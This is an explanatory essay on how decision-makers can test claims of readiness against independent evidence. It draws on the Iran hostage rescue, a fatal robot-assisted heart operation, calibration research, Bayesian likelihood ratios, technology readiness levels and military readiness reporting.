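# Checking claims of readiness against independent evidence in high-stakes decisions

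## What a readiness claim says and why it needs checking

A readiness claim is a statement that a person, unit, organisation or system can carry out a stated task, under stated conditions, by a stated time. Surgeons make such claims before they attempt an operation that is new to them, and officers make them before a raid. They usually know the work better than any outsider, but they also misjudge themselves and often stand to gain from being judged ready. Hospitals, armed forces, intelligence services and nuclear authorities have therefore developed ways to check such claims against independent evidence.

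Suppose a heart surgeon wants to repair valves with a surgical robot that her team has never used on a patient. She tells the hospital's medical director that the team is ready. The surgeon is the claimant, the person who makes the claim. Claimants are usually the people who will do the task or their superiors. The medical director is the decision-maker, who must choose whether to go ahead, wait or cancel. *Surgical Innovation, New Techniques and Technologies* (2019), a good-practice guide from the Royal College of Surgeons of England, says that a surgeon who wants to depart significantly from established practice outside a research programme must discuss the technique with experienced colleagues, get the medical director's formal approval and follow the hospital's procedure for committee approval.

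The organisation that claims a facility is ready can also be the one that decides whether the claim is right. The US Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), an order on reactors and other nuclear facilities, requires a federal official to approve the first startup of a reactor or a newly built facility. But on the department's sites, a senior official of the contractor that runs the facility can approve a restart after a shutdown of more than two years or after a major modification. The main safeguards in those cases are the department's say over the review plan and a rule that reviewers may not assess work for which they are directly responsible.

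### Ability, plan and circumstances

Someone who says "We are ready" is claiming that they can do the task, that the plan is adequate, and that circumstances will be favorable, including the weather, an opponent's actions, or help others have promised. They can be right about their ability but wrong about the plan or the circumstances.

The American attempt to rescue the embassy staff held hostage in Tehran shows that a force can set out with enough equipment and still have too little working when the mission needs it. On 24 April 1980 eight helicopters left the aircraft carrier Nimitz for a refuelling site in the Iranian desert, nearly 600 nautical miles away. The commanders had decided beforehand that the mission would continue only with at least six working helicopters at the site. One crew landed on the way because of signs of a failing rotor blade, another turned back in a dust cloud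 with broken instruments, and a third reached the site with a hydraulic failure that nobody could repair in time. With only five working helicopters left, the commander called the mission off. During the withdrawal a helicopter struck a refuelling aircraft and eight men died.

Six senior officers who had taken no part in the rescue mission reviewed it for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980). They judged the people who commanded, planned and flew it the best qualified available, which does not establish that they were good enough for a task at the upper limits of human capacity. They called the plan adequate except in its provision for backup helicopters and bad weather. The planners had chosen eight helicopters partly on the basis of eighteen months of records for the whole fleet, but the reviewers thought an unconstrained planner would have wanted at least ten. The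 pilots met two areas of suspended dust that the night's forecast had not predicted, lost sight of one another and arrived up to 85 minutes late.

The dust was only partly bad luck. A table in the mission's weather annex showed how often such dust occurred, by place and month, but the helicopter pilots said nobody had told them about it. Nobody could control the weather, but the plan should have included preparing the crews for it. A decision-maker who hears "the weather has to hold" should ask what happens if it doesn't, because the answer often shows that something treated as an outside circumstance is something the plan should cover.

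The reviewers acknowledged that they were writing with hindsight. They concluded that no single action or omission had caused the failure and that the decision to go ahead had been justified. A mission's failure or lucky success is therefore weak evidence of whether the claim of readiness was true.

In surgery, all three parts can fail in a single operation. Stephen Pettitt, aged 69, died after a robot-assisted valve repair at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle in 2015, the first operation of its kind in the UK. As BBC News reported in *Newcastle robot surgery inquest*, the inquest heard that the lead surgeon had had no one-to-one training on the robot. Two proctors, expert doctors there to advise, left during the operation. They were not on the register of the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in Britain, and so could not have stepped in. Any plan that relied on them to take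 over in an emergency was therefore faulty even before they left.

### What the claimant knows and does not know

A decision-maker who ignored what claimants say and looked only at records and tests would lose a good deal of information. A crew knows which checks it skips when it is late, which gauge sticks, and whether its members still believe in the job, and little of this is written down. In the rescue mission, the helicopters carried two navigation systems that the task force had added during the preparations. An equipment list would have suggested that the navigation problem was solved, but the crews had received only limited training on the systems and expressed low confidence in them and in their own ability to use them.

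Similar evidence emerged about the Newcastle operation. According to Eastern Eye's *Heart surgeon turned down training on pioneering robot he used in operation*, the coroner heard that the surgeon had reportedly admitted to a colleague that he could undergo more training. If the report is right, the most useful evidence about his readiness was his own view of his training, which he had shared with a colleague.

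Still, the self-report cannot settle the question, partly because a team can misjudge its own readiness. Surgeons speak of a learning curve, the period of increased risk to patients while a surgeon or team gains competence in a procedure. The Royal College of Surgeons of England warns that a team may not notice it is on the steepest part of the curve until it has moved past it. The team's opinion of itself is then least reliable when the medical director has to rely on it.

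Judging one's own readiness takes two separate skills. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. Of the operations to which a surgeon gives a 90% chance of success, nine in ten should go well. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. A surgeon who gives every operation a 90% chance may be well calibrated on average, but those estimates don't help distinguish risky operations from routine ones. The usual size of errors in calibration and discrimination has to be measured, and it varies with the kind of task and with how people are asked about their confidence.

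The rescue planners are a rough example of people believing they were ready before they were. By 8 February 1980, after an exercise, commanders and planners believed for the first time that they had the means to carry out the rescue. The officers who reviewed the mission for the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that the force was not realistically capable of it until the end of March, about seven weeks later. The comparison is limited evidence, because the reviewers knew the outcome and the plan had changed between the two dates.

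A readiness claim is also open to doubt when the person making it has a stake in the answer. A surgeon may have ties to the company that makes the device, earn fees and reputation from the new procedure, or feel pressure from patients who came to her because she offers it. These interests can affect her judgment even if she is honest. The College repeats a warning that the natural wish for a good result can bias how surgeons treat patients and how they collect and report their data. It also points out that the hospital can have a financial conflict, in which case the hospital, as decision-maker, needs oversight as well as the surgeon.

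Claimants also see only part of the situation. The pilot who turned back in the dust over Iran was a few minutes from flying out of it. He later indicated that he would have continued had he known that the air was clear at the refuelling site, but he was under strict radio silence and neither asked nor was told. One more working helicopter would have let the mission proceed. His judgement may have been sound given what he knew. The planners had a similar problem. They considered having a small group of outsiders criticise the plan as it developed, but decided against it for the sake of secrecy, and so reviewed their own work.

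### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can err by acting when the claimant is not ready (premature go-ahead) or by waiting when the claimant is ready (needless delay).

The Newcastle operation went ahead too early, and the harm this caused is unusually clear. The inquest heard that conventional open-heart surgery would have carried a 1% to 2% risk of death, so Pettitt would more likely than not have survived it. Waiting until the surgeon had trained would have done this patient little harm, because a good alternative existed. The coroner also found an "absence of any benchmark" for training on new treatments, BBC News reported, so nobody at the hospital had a standard for judging the surgeon's readiness. The Royal College of Surgeons of England has since published *Robotic-Assisted Surgery* (2023), which has sections on determining competence and on the role of the proctor.

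The harm from needless delay is harder to see, because no coroner investigates when a patient misses out on a better operation. In The Clinical Services Journal's *Finding a faster pathway for surgical innovations*, the same College takes the other side of the argument, reporting that patients may be missing out because hospitals are slow to adopt new techniques. Its 2019 guide gives the example of sentinel lymph node biopsy, which checks whether a cancer has begun to spread. British surgeons and managers at first resisted it because they thought the evidence was insufficient, and its advocates had to press for a national training programme.

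Waiting to confirm readiness can also destroy it. The helicopter part of the Iranian mission needed eight hours of darkness, plus an hour in reserve. By 1 May the night would have shrunk to nine hours and sixteen minutes. By 10 May the heat would have reduced the helicopters' performance so much that the force would have needed more of them. A readiness claim therefore needs a date, because a force that was ready in late April would not necessarily have been ready in June.

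Given the same evidence, a stricter decision-maker gives fewer premature go-aheads but causes more needless delays. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it can take time or create other risks. A review under the Department of Energy order normally takes a week of reading documents, a week of interviews and demonstrations on site, and a week of writing, and the contractor should give notice at least 90 days before it begins. For the rescue planners, each additional reviewer increased the risk of a leak. They may have given that risk too much weight. The reviewers who later examined the rescue thought that a few carefully chosen outsiders could have joined without necessarily weakening security, though they called the question of secrecy their most difficult judgement.

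### How much a "yes" is worth

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives a way of working out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a statement is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

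new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claimant is ready than if not. The odds before seeing the evidence can come from the outcomes of a reference class, a set of similar past cases.

In a hypothetical example, half of all comparable surgical teams turn out to be ready, so the odds that a team is ready are 1 to 1 before the medical director asks. Nine in ten ready teams say they are ready, but so do six in ten unready ones. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is therefore 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5, and the new odds are 1.5 to 1. A "yes" raises the probability that the team is ready only from 50% to 60%.

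If the surgeon had said "no", the calculation would change. One in ten ready teams says "no", compared with four in ten unready ones, so the ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.4, or one quarter. The odds of readiness become 1 to 4, and the probability falls to 20%. On these figures, a "no" shifts the odds by a factor of four, while a "yes" shifts them by a factor of only one and a half. Where claimants lean towards "yes", a decision-maker has good reason to make it easy for them to say "no".

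The arithmetic follows from the idea, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. Here the competing hypothesis is that the team is not ready, and a claim of readiness does little to undermine it when unready teams make that claim almost as often as ready ones.

The medical director might try to strengthen the case by asking the anaesthetist, who also says yes. If the anaesthetist is only repeating what the surgeon told him, he would have said yes whether or not the team was ready. The likelihood ratio of his answer, once the surgeon has spoken, is therefore 1, and the odds should not change. Multiplying by 1.5 again would be circular reporting, in which a decision-maker receives one original report by several routes and counts it several times.

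The medical director needs independent evidence, meaning evidence whose errors do not come from the claimant or from another source already counted. When such evidence supports a claim, it is called corroboration. A mentor from another hospital who has watched the team operate in a simulator can provide it. Independence is a matter of degree, though, and a report written by someone else is not necessarily independent. If the mentor and the surgeon learned the technique on the same manufacturer's course, they may both miss the same problems.

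The Department of Energy described readiness reviews as independent verification in an earlier version of its order, and said that managers should not use them as tools to achieve readiness. A contractor who waits for the reviewers to find the defects has claimed readiness without knowing whether it has been achieved.

### The order of work

In the hospital example, the medical director would first estimate the likely error in the surgeon's claim from what happened to other teams that made similar claims. He would then ask her to specify the claim: which operation, on which patients, with whom in the room, by what date, and what result would show that she was wrong. Once the claim is specific, he could corroborate it through people who did not get their opinion from her, and test it by having someone else observe the team perform the procedure in a simulator. If much depends on the test,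 he could order a back-check, in which another person remeasures a sample of what the first checker reported. After these checks, he would weigh the results together, giving each piece of evidence its own likelihood ratio and counting nothing twice. Finally, he would decide whether to go ahead, wait or cancel, considering how much a premature go-ahead would harm the patient and how much a delay would.

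## How accurate people are about their own readiness

The medical director's first task is to estimate how inaccurate a surgeon's claim of readiness is likely to be. The largest body of evidence compares people's ratings of their own ability with their measured performance. It comes mostly from students, employees and athletes, and it is of little use for estimating deliberate misreporting, which requires other safeguards.

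### Self-ratings against measured ability

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses, each pooling the results of many studies, on the correlation between self-rated ability and an outside measure such as a test score, a grade or a supervisor's rating. A correlation of 0 means that self-ratings do not predict performance, and a correlation of 1 means that they predict it perfectly. The mean across the 22 was .29, with a standard deviation of .11.

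The lowest figure, .09, was for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions, and the highest, .63, was for competence in a language. Zell and Krizan think feedback explains much of this gap. Language learners constantly find out whether others have understood them, while people who think they can spot a liar rarely learn whether they were right.

The correlation also varied with the question people answered and the task they faced:

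| Comparison | Mean correlations |
|---|---|
| Question about a specific task / about ability in general | .28 / .18 |
| Objective scoring / another person's judgement | .30 / .22 |
| Familiar task / unfamiliar task | .32 / .26 |
| Simple task / highly complex task | .32 / .20 |
| Self-rating after the task / before it | .29 / .27 |

Each row rests on between two and eight meta-analyses, and Zell and Krizan did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the smaller differences are only suggestive. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt readiness claims, because people usually ask for them when a task is complex and at least partly new. The decision-maker can't make the task simpler but can ask more specific questions about it.

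The tests contain errors too, which makes self-knowledge look worse than it is. In ten meta-analyses that reported results with and without a correction for these errors, the correction raised the average correlation from .27 to .35. A later meta-analysis, *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, found an overall correlation of .32 (confidence interval .29 to .35), almost the same as Zell and Krizan's.

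### What a correlation of .29 is worth

If self-ratings and performance both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, someone at the 90th percentile of self-rating is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Multiplying this by the correlation of .29 gives an expected performance 0.37 standard deviations above the average, or about the 64th percentile. At .63, the correlation for language, the same self-rating would predict the 79th percentile. Individuals would vary widely around these predictions. With a correlation of .29, about 35% of people who rate themselves at the 90th percentile would perform below the median.

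Under the same assumptions, suppose that the better half of performers count as ready and that everyone whose self-rating is above the median answers "yes". About 59% of the ready people and 41% of the unready ones then say "yes", which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, close to the ratio in the invented example of the surgical teams. Real claimants may say "yes" even when their self-ratings are well below the median, which would change the ratio.

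A correlation shows how well self-ratings rank people, but it can't show whether everyone rates themselves too high. If every member of a class overestimated their exam mark by exactly 20 points, the correlation between estimates and marks would be a perfect 1. Zell and Krizan note that their figures don't show the direction or size of any bias. A medical director can make some use of the ranking when comparing five surgeons, but also needs to know about the bias when assessing only one.

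### Doctors who rate themselves

*Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 studies, selected from 725 articles, that compared doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure. It excluded studies of medical students. Of the 20 comparisons in the 17 studies, 13 showed little, no or an inverse relationship, and 7 showed a positive one.

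Six of the studies asked doctors to predict how they would perform, which is close to a readiness claim. Four of them found little or no relationship between prediction and performance. In one of those four, 30 junior doctors in Australia rated their confidence in routine procedures and then carried them out in front of observers. They scored significantly lower than they had rated themselves on all seven parts of the examination. In the fifth study, by contrast, doctors who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox were better at diagnosing it from case descriptions and photographs.

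In the sixth study, 22 newly qualified British doctors rated their clinical skills much as their supervisors did, but the self-ratings had no significant correlation with scores in a practical examination. A trainee and a supervisor may therefore share a good opinion of the trainee's skills that a test would not support.

In a study of 93 clinicians who injected a simulated knee, the more confident ones tended to do somewhat worse. The correlation between confidence and performance was −.25.

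Davis and colleagues conclude that doctors have a limited ability to assess themselves, but acknowledge that the evidence is poor. The studies measured such different skills that the reviewers did not pool them, and most studies did not blind the outside assessors to the self-ratings. Classifying each result only as positive or not also exaggerates how often self-assessment fails. A study of 22 people would usually miss a true correlation of .29, so several studies finding "no relationship" are compatible with the weak positive correlation of .22 that Zell and Krizan list for medical skills.

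### Three kinds of overconfidence

In *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished three errors that researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation is believing that one's performance is better than it is, as when a team expects to finish a repair in two hours but takes three. Overplacement is wrongly believing that one is better than others. Overprecision is being too sure that one's estimate is accurate.

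Moore and Healy gave students 18 short quizzes, some easy and some hard, and asked them to estimate their own scores and other people's. On the hard quizzes, students overestimated their scores but thought they had done worse than others. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others.

Moore and Healy explain these errors without assuming vanity. People have imperfect information about how they did, and even less about how others did, so they rely on what they expected beforehand. For example, a student might expect quiz scores of about 5 out of 10, then take a quiz on which nearly everyone, including her, scores 2. She senses that it went badly and guesses 3 for herself. Because she knows less about the others, she guesses 4 for them. She has overestimated her own score and still placed herself below average.

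A team facing a very hard task may sincerely say that other teams would do it better and still be too optimistic about its own chance of success, so the decision-maker needs to ask about that chance directly.

People can also underrate themselves, both compared with others and compared with their own test results. Justin Kruger, in *Lake Wobegon Be Gone!* (1999), found that students rated themselves above average at easy skills such as using a computer mouse, but below average at hard ones such as juggling and programming. They could not all be below average, so some must have underrated themselves. In Davis and colleagues' review, some general practitioners in New Zealand who reported gaps in their knowledge then scored well on a test of it. A decision-maker who marks down every self-rating by a fixed amount will therefore hold back some people who are ready.

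Overprecision, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow, is more consistent. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value of various quantities. About 40% of the ranges missed the true value, instead of the expected 2%. After feedback, more than 20% still missed. So a surgeon who says that an operation will take "between three and four hours" has probably given too narrow a range, even if her middle estimate is sound. If the hospital books the operating theatre for four hours, it has no margin for a longer operation.

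### Estimates of time

A readiness claim includes a date, and people tend to set it too early because they underestimate how long their own task will take, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses when they would submit them. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The students also estimated how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and the average of those estimates, 49 days, was still too short.

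In other experiments in the same paper, people who thought aloud while making predictions mostly described how the upcoming work would go and seldom mentioned how earlier work had gone. When the researchers told people to recall past tasks and connect them with the present one, the optimistic bias disappeared. This is one argument for starting from a reference class.

Observers who predicted other people's completion times made more use of past experience, but they erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how long the work would take. Relying on an outsider's estimate may therefore prevent a premature go-ahead but cause a needless delay. A decision-maker who has both the outsider's estimate and the person's own has some reason to suspect that the actual time lies between them.

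### The least skilled

Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that poor performers often don't know they are poor. If so, a decision-maker can't rely on them to rule themselves out. Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logical reasoning. Those in the lowest quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd, while the best performers underestimated their standing. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes much the same skill as producing it, so people who reason badly can't see the flaws in their reasoning.

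The pattern has appeared many times since. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* reports that people in the lowest quarter overestimate themselves by 37 percentile points on average, while people in the highest quarter underestimate themselves by 20.

Lack of skill may not be what causes low scorers to overestimate themselves. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller, in *Unskilled, Unaware, or Both?* (2002), traced much of the pattern to regression to the mean. When two measures are only loosely related, people who are extreme on one are, on average, closer to the middle on the other. The lowest scorers can't place themselves much below their true rank, so nearly all their errors are overestimates. Some of them also had bad luck on the test, so their self-rating may be more accurate than their score. Krueger and Mueller also attributed part of the pattern to a general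 tendency for people to think themselves better than average.

A rough calculation shows how much these two factors can explain. It uses the later meta-analysis's correlation of .32 and assumes normal distributions and, at first, that people neither overrate nor underrate themselves on average. The lowest quarter, whose true average is the 12th or 13th percentile, would then place themselves at about the 38th, and the highest quarter at about the 62nd. Each group would be wrong by about 26 points, even though neither was especially bad at judging itself. If everyone also rated themselves 9 points too high, the lowest quarter would overrate themselves by 35 points and the highest would underrate themselves by 17, close to the reported 37 and 20.

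In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is (Mostly) a Statistical Artefact* (2020), Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested whether low scorers still show less insight into their own ability after accounting for such effects. They compared the self-rated intelligence of 929 people with their scores on a reasoning test. If low scorers lacked insight, their self-ratings should have scattered more widely around the general trend, or the trend should have bent at the lower end. They found no significant sign of either.

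Other evidence favours a weaker version of Kruger and Dunning's account. In their original paper, a short lesson in logic made poor performers better at judging which of their answers were right, which regression alone doesn't predict. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths repeated two of the original studies with thousands of participants and concluded that low performers are worse at telling whether an answer is correct (*A Rational Model of the Dunning–Kruger Effect Supports Insensitivity to Evidence in Low Performers*, 2021). These studies suggest that low performers probably have less insight on some tasks, but that the famous graph greatly overstates the difference.

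Under either explanation, the medical director can't rely on unprepared teams to withdraw, because teams that would fail a test tend to describe themselves as average or a little better. Which explanation is right matters more when he chooses a remedy. If a team lacks the skill to notice its own mistakes, asking it to reflect harder will do little, and it may need some training before its self-assessment is useful.

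### Experienced people with a new tool

People with years of practice can still misjudge their own performance when they use a new tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The study recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task.

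The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had done so by 20%. The tasks on which they could use AI actually took 19% longer. Doing the work barely changed their opinion. Similarly, self-ratings in Zell and Krizan's synthesis were hardly more accurate after a test than before it.

The developers could still tell long tasks from short ones, though they were wrong about whether the tool helped. The correlation between forecast and actual time was .64 for tasks with AI and .59 for tasks without it. A surgeon may likewise know which patients will be difficult but misjudge how the robot affects her performance.

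People who had no part in the work predicted the result no more accurately. Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who expected AI to reduce the time taken by 39% and 38%, respectively.

The trial covered a few developers working on large, mature projects they knew well, with the AI tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to other settings or later tools, and METR's newer work supports that warning. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

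METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. The test therefore missed the people who believed most strongly in AI and the tasks on which they expected it to help most. Their belief may well be more accurate than it was in early 2025, but it is harder to check because it makes them less willing to do the unaided work needed for comparison.

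Self-reported gains from AI have meanwhile grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median answers about how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. People may use AI for extra tasks that go quickly but matter little, so a gain in speed need not bring an equal gain in value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, though they may have overcorrected.

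Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains. In informal polls at the AI company Anthropic, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which was assessing the company, treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff had given them with little thought.

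METR has also tried methods that depend less on what people believe. A prototype (METR, 2026) used an AI model to read 5,305 records of work by seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but the records covered only tasks for which the staff had chosen to use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave everyone the same task, so participants couldn't leave out tasks they cared about. People with the AI model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Both groups had AI, so the pilot didn't compare working with AI to working without it. As of May 2026, the only study METR knew of that had compared developers' beliefs about AI with an experiment on the same people and the same measure was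 its own 2025 trial.

### Confidence that helps people perform

Some overconfidence may be useful to the people who have it. In *Expectations and Performance* (1979), Robert Weinberg, Daniel Gould and Allen Jackson had participants compete with a stranger to see who could hold a leg extended for longer. They presented the stranger to some participants as having a knee injury and to others as a track athlete. Participants who thought their rival was injured held out longer, though only their expectations differed.

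Confidence can also hurt performance when success depends more on care than on persistence. In *Two Studies Examining the Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2002), Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues raised the confidence of 43 of 87 students playing a game of logical deduction, and those students did worse on the next round. In a second experiment, more confident players were more likely to make logical errors, apparently because they overrated how well they had used the clues they already had.

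A commander may thus have good reason to build up a team's confidence just before a raid, and less reason while the team is still checking its equipment and plan. In both cases, what the team says afterwards is weaker evidence for whoever must decide. Suppose that, in the example of the surgical teams, a rousing speech raises the share who say "yes" from 90% to 95% among the ready and from 60% to 80% among the unready. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" falls from 1.5 to about 1.2, so a "yes" now raises a 50% probability of readiness to 54% instead of 60%. A "no" still cuts the odds of readiness to a quarter of what they were, but half as many teams give that answer.

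The decision-maker can avoid some of this loss by asking about readiness before the speech, and by asking someone other than the person who will give it. A commander who has spent a month persuading a team that it can succeed has probably persuaded himself too.

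## Turning "we are ready" into statements that can be checked

The heart surgeon's claim, "We are ready to use the robot", is hard to check because almost any result would fit it. If the first operation goes badly, she can say that the patient was unusually ill or that she meant simpler cases. The medical director can ask her to replace the claim with statements that each give a task, the conditions, a standard, a date and an observation that would show the statement to be false.

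The Iranian rescue mission required at least six working helicopters, a condition that could be checked. When only five worked, nobody had to debate whether the force was still ready enough. Specific questions may also draw slightly more accurate answers, as Zell and Krizan's synthesis suggested.

### From a vague claim to a list

The medical director starts with the task. "Using the robot" could mean any operation, so the surgeon narrows it to repairing a leak in the heart's mitral valve in adults who have never had heart surgery. He then asks who will be in the room. She names her team and a proctor, and he asks whether the proctor may lawfully take over, because the proctors in Newcastle could not. Her first standard is that the operation should "go smoothly". He asks what an observer with a stopwatch would write down, and she proposes a time limit. Finally, she sets 1 March for the first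 patient and works back to set dates for training and drills.

The finished list might look like this. The figures are invented, and a real hospital would take them from experienced teams.

| Task and conditions | Standard | Date | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon repairs a mitral valve on a simulator with the team that will operate | Three sound repairs in a row, each within 150 minutes | 1 February | An outside mentor sees a failed or slower repair among the three |
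| The team switches from the robot to open surgery in a drill, without warning | Ready to operate by hand within 10 minutes | 1 February | The mentor times a slower switch |
| The surgeon chooses the first ten patients | All ten meet the written criteria | 15 February | A cardiologist from another hospital rejects one |
| A proctor attends each of the first ten operations from start to finish | Licensed to operate in Britain and free all day | 15 February | The proctor is not on the register or has a train to catch |
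| Intensive care keeps a bed free for each patient | A named bed and nurse | The day before each operation | The ward has given the bed to someone else |

The list leaves out patient survival, the result that matters most, because deaths are too rare to test a new team quickly. Suppose a ready team loses 2% of its patients and an unready one loses 10%. The chance of ten operations without a death is about 82% for the ready team and 35% for the unready one. Ten survivals give a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3 in favor of readiness, and by then an unready team would have operated on ten people. The simulator and the drill can expose a problem before anyone is hurt.

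A list also shows how many things have to go right. If the surgeon is 95% sure of each of the five statements, and they are independent, there is about a 77% chance that all five are true. She and the medical director should write down the standards before the tests, because a team that has just finished in 160 minutes will easily think of reasons why 160 is good enough.

### Technology readiness levels

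Engineers have a ready-made scale for claims about new technology. NASA began developing it in the 1970s, and John Mankins set out its nine levels in *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995). Each level requires a particular kind of evidence:

| Level | What the developers have achieved | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principle | Published research |
| 2 | Worked out a practical use | A written concept, with its feasibility and benefits |
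| 3 | Shown that the critical function can work | Calculations and experiments that support the predictions |
| 4 | Made the components work in a laboratory | Laboratory test results |
| 5 | Made them work in a relevant environment | Results of tests under the important stresses of real use, such as vacuum or vibration |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype system in a relevant environment | Results for the prototype under those stresses |
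| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the real environment | Results from, for example, a test in space |
| 8 | Completed and qualified the final system | Tests showing that it meets its requirements |
| 9 | Used the final system successfully in real missions | Mission records |

Engineers first identify the technologies that a system depends on and rate the maturity of each one. The system then gets the rating of its least mature critical technology, so eight proven parts can't make up for one that has worked only in a laboratory.

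A technology readiness level applies only to the environment in which engineers tested the technology. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket flew with guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4. The new rocket gained horizontal speed faster, a number grew too large for the software to store, and the rocket broke up within a minute of launch. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the guidance unit with the new rocket's flight path. NASA generally moves a proven technology back to level 5 when engineers put it into a different system or environment, until new tests raise it again.

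The scale also leaves out the people who use the technology. A surgical robot used in thousands of successful operations could be at level 9 even if the surgeon operating it has had no one-to-one training on it.

### How military units rate themselves

Military ratings cover people and training as well as equipment. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1997), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, describes the scale American units use. A C-1 unit can carry out its full wartime mission, a C-2 unit most of it, and a C-3 unit major portions of it. A C-4 unit needs more resources or training before it can carry out its mission. A C-5 unit is undergoing a change ordered by its service and is not prepared for its mission.

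A unit bases its rating on four areas. For personnel, it compares the number of people it has available with the number its wartime mission requires. It does the same for equipment and supplies on hand, and also reports what percentage of its equipment is in working order. Each percentage falls into a band with its own rating. The commander judges how well the unit is trained, using personal observation and evaluation results.

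The overall rating is normally the lowest of the four, so a unit with enough people and good training but too few vehicles gets a low rating unless the commander decides the calculated rating is misleading and changes it. In the U.S. Space Force, commanders who want to raise the overall rating must send a waiver request up the chain of command.

In a second assessment, described in GAO's *Military Readiness* (2011), commanders answer "Yes", "Qualified Yes" or "No" to whether their unit can perform its mission. "Qualified Yes" means that the commander expects the unit to succeed under most conditions but has not seen it do so in training or operations.

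### What auditors found

In 1997 GAO told Congress that formal reports had sometimes shown higher readiness than information from the field supported. Officers described frequent deployments, personnel shortages and money diverted from readiness accounts, while the ratings stayed fairly stable. Army commanders generally estimated that a unit needed three to six months to recover its combat skills after a peace operation, yet the ratings of returning units hardly fell.

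Some of this gap may have arisen because many officers were worried about what would happen if conditions continued, while a C-rating describes only the present. GAO would not say conclusively that the returning units should have reported lower ratings. An Army division due to deploy early in a war showed a clearer contradiction, rating itself C-1 overall but C-4 for chemical and biological equipment. The rules allowed this, so anyone who read only the overall rating would have missed the weakness.

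By 2011 the services had added more data and clearer criteria, which GAO said had generally improved the reports. But units still applied the rules differently. The Marine Corps told commanders to answer "No" if their unit was C-3 or worse, and "Yes" or "Qualified Yes" if it was C-1 or C-2. Each month from May 2010 to January 2011, between 24% and 33% of units broke this rule. In the Army, about 15% of units that rated themselves C-4 also said they could do their mission, a combination that the Army's regulation described as illogical.

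"Qualified Yes" had acquired opposite meanings. Officials at Marine Corps headquarters said it meant that a unit had trained for the mission but was not yet certified. Some units used it when they had not trained for the mission but thought they could manage it. The damage was limited because an estimated 94% of Marine commanders who gave this answer added an explanation, which readers could use if they received it with the rating.

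GAO also found that 49% of Marine reports were late. More than half of those were only one to four days late, which matters little for a unit whose condition changes slowly. The Defense Department rejected GAO's recommendations and said its controls were adequate.

The Army had meanwhile told every unit returning from deployment to report C-5 during a recovery period (six months for active units). An Army study that GAO cited in 1997 had recommended something similar for units returning from peace operations. That change would have corrected ratings that looked too high, but GAO objected to the new rule because it hid differences between returning units, some of which could still have responded to an emergency.

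In *United States Marine Corps Aviation Squadron Aircraft Readiness Reporting* (2018), the Pentagon's inspector general compared reports from ten squadrons with maintenance data and the reporting rules. The auditors did not choose the squadrons at random. Nine commanders failed to report the "present state" of their aircraft, five overstated how many could fly at least one kind of mission, and four misreported whether they had the equipment for their tasks.

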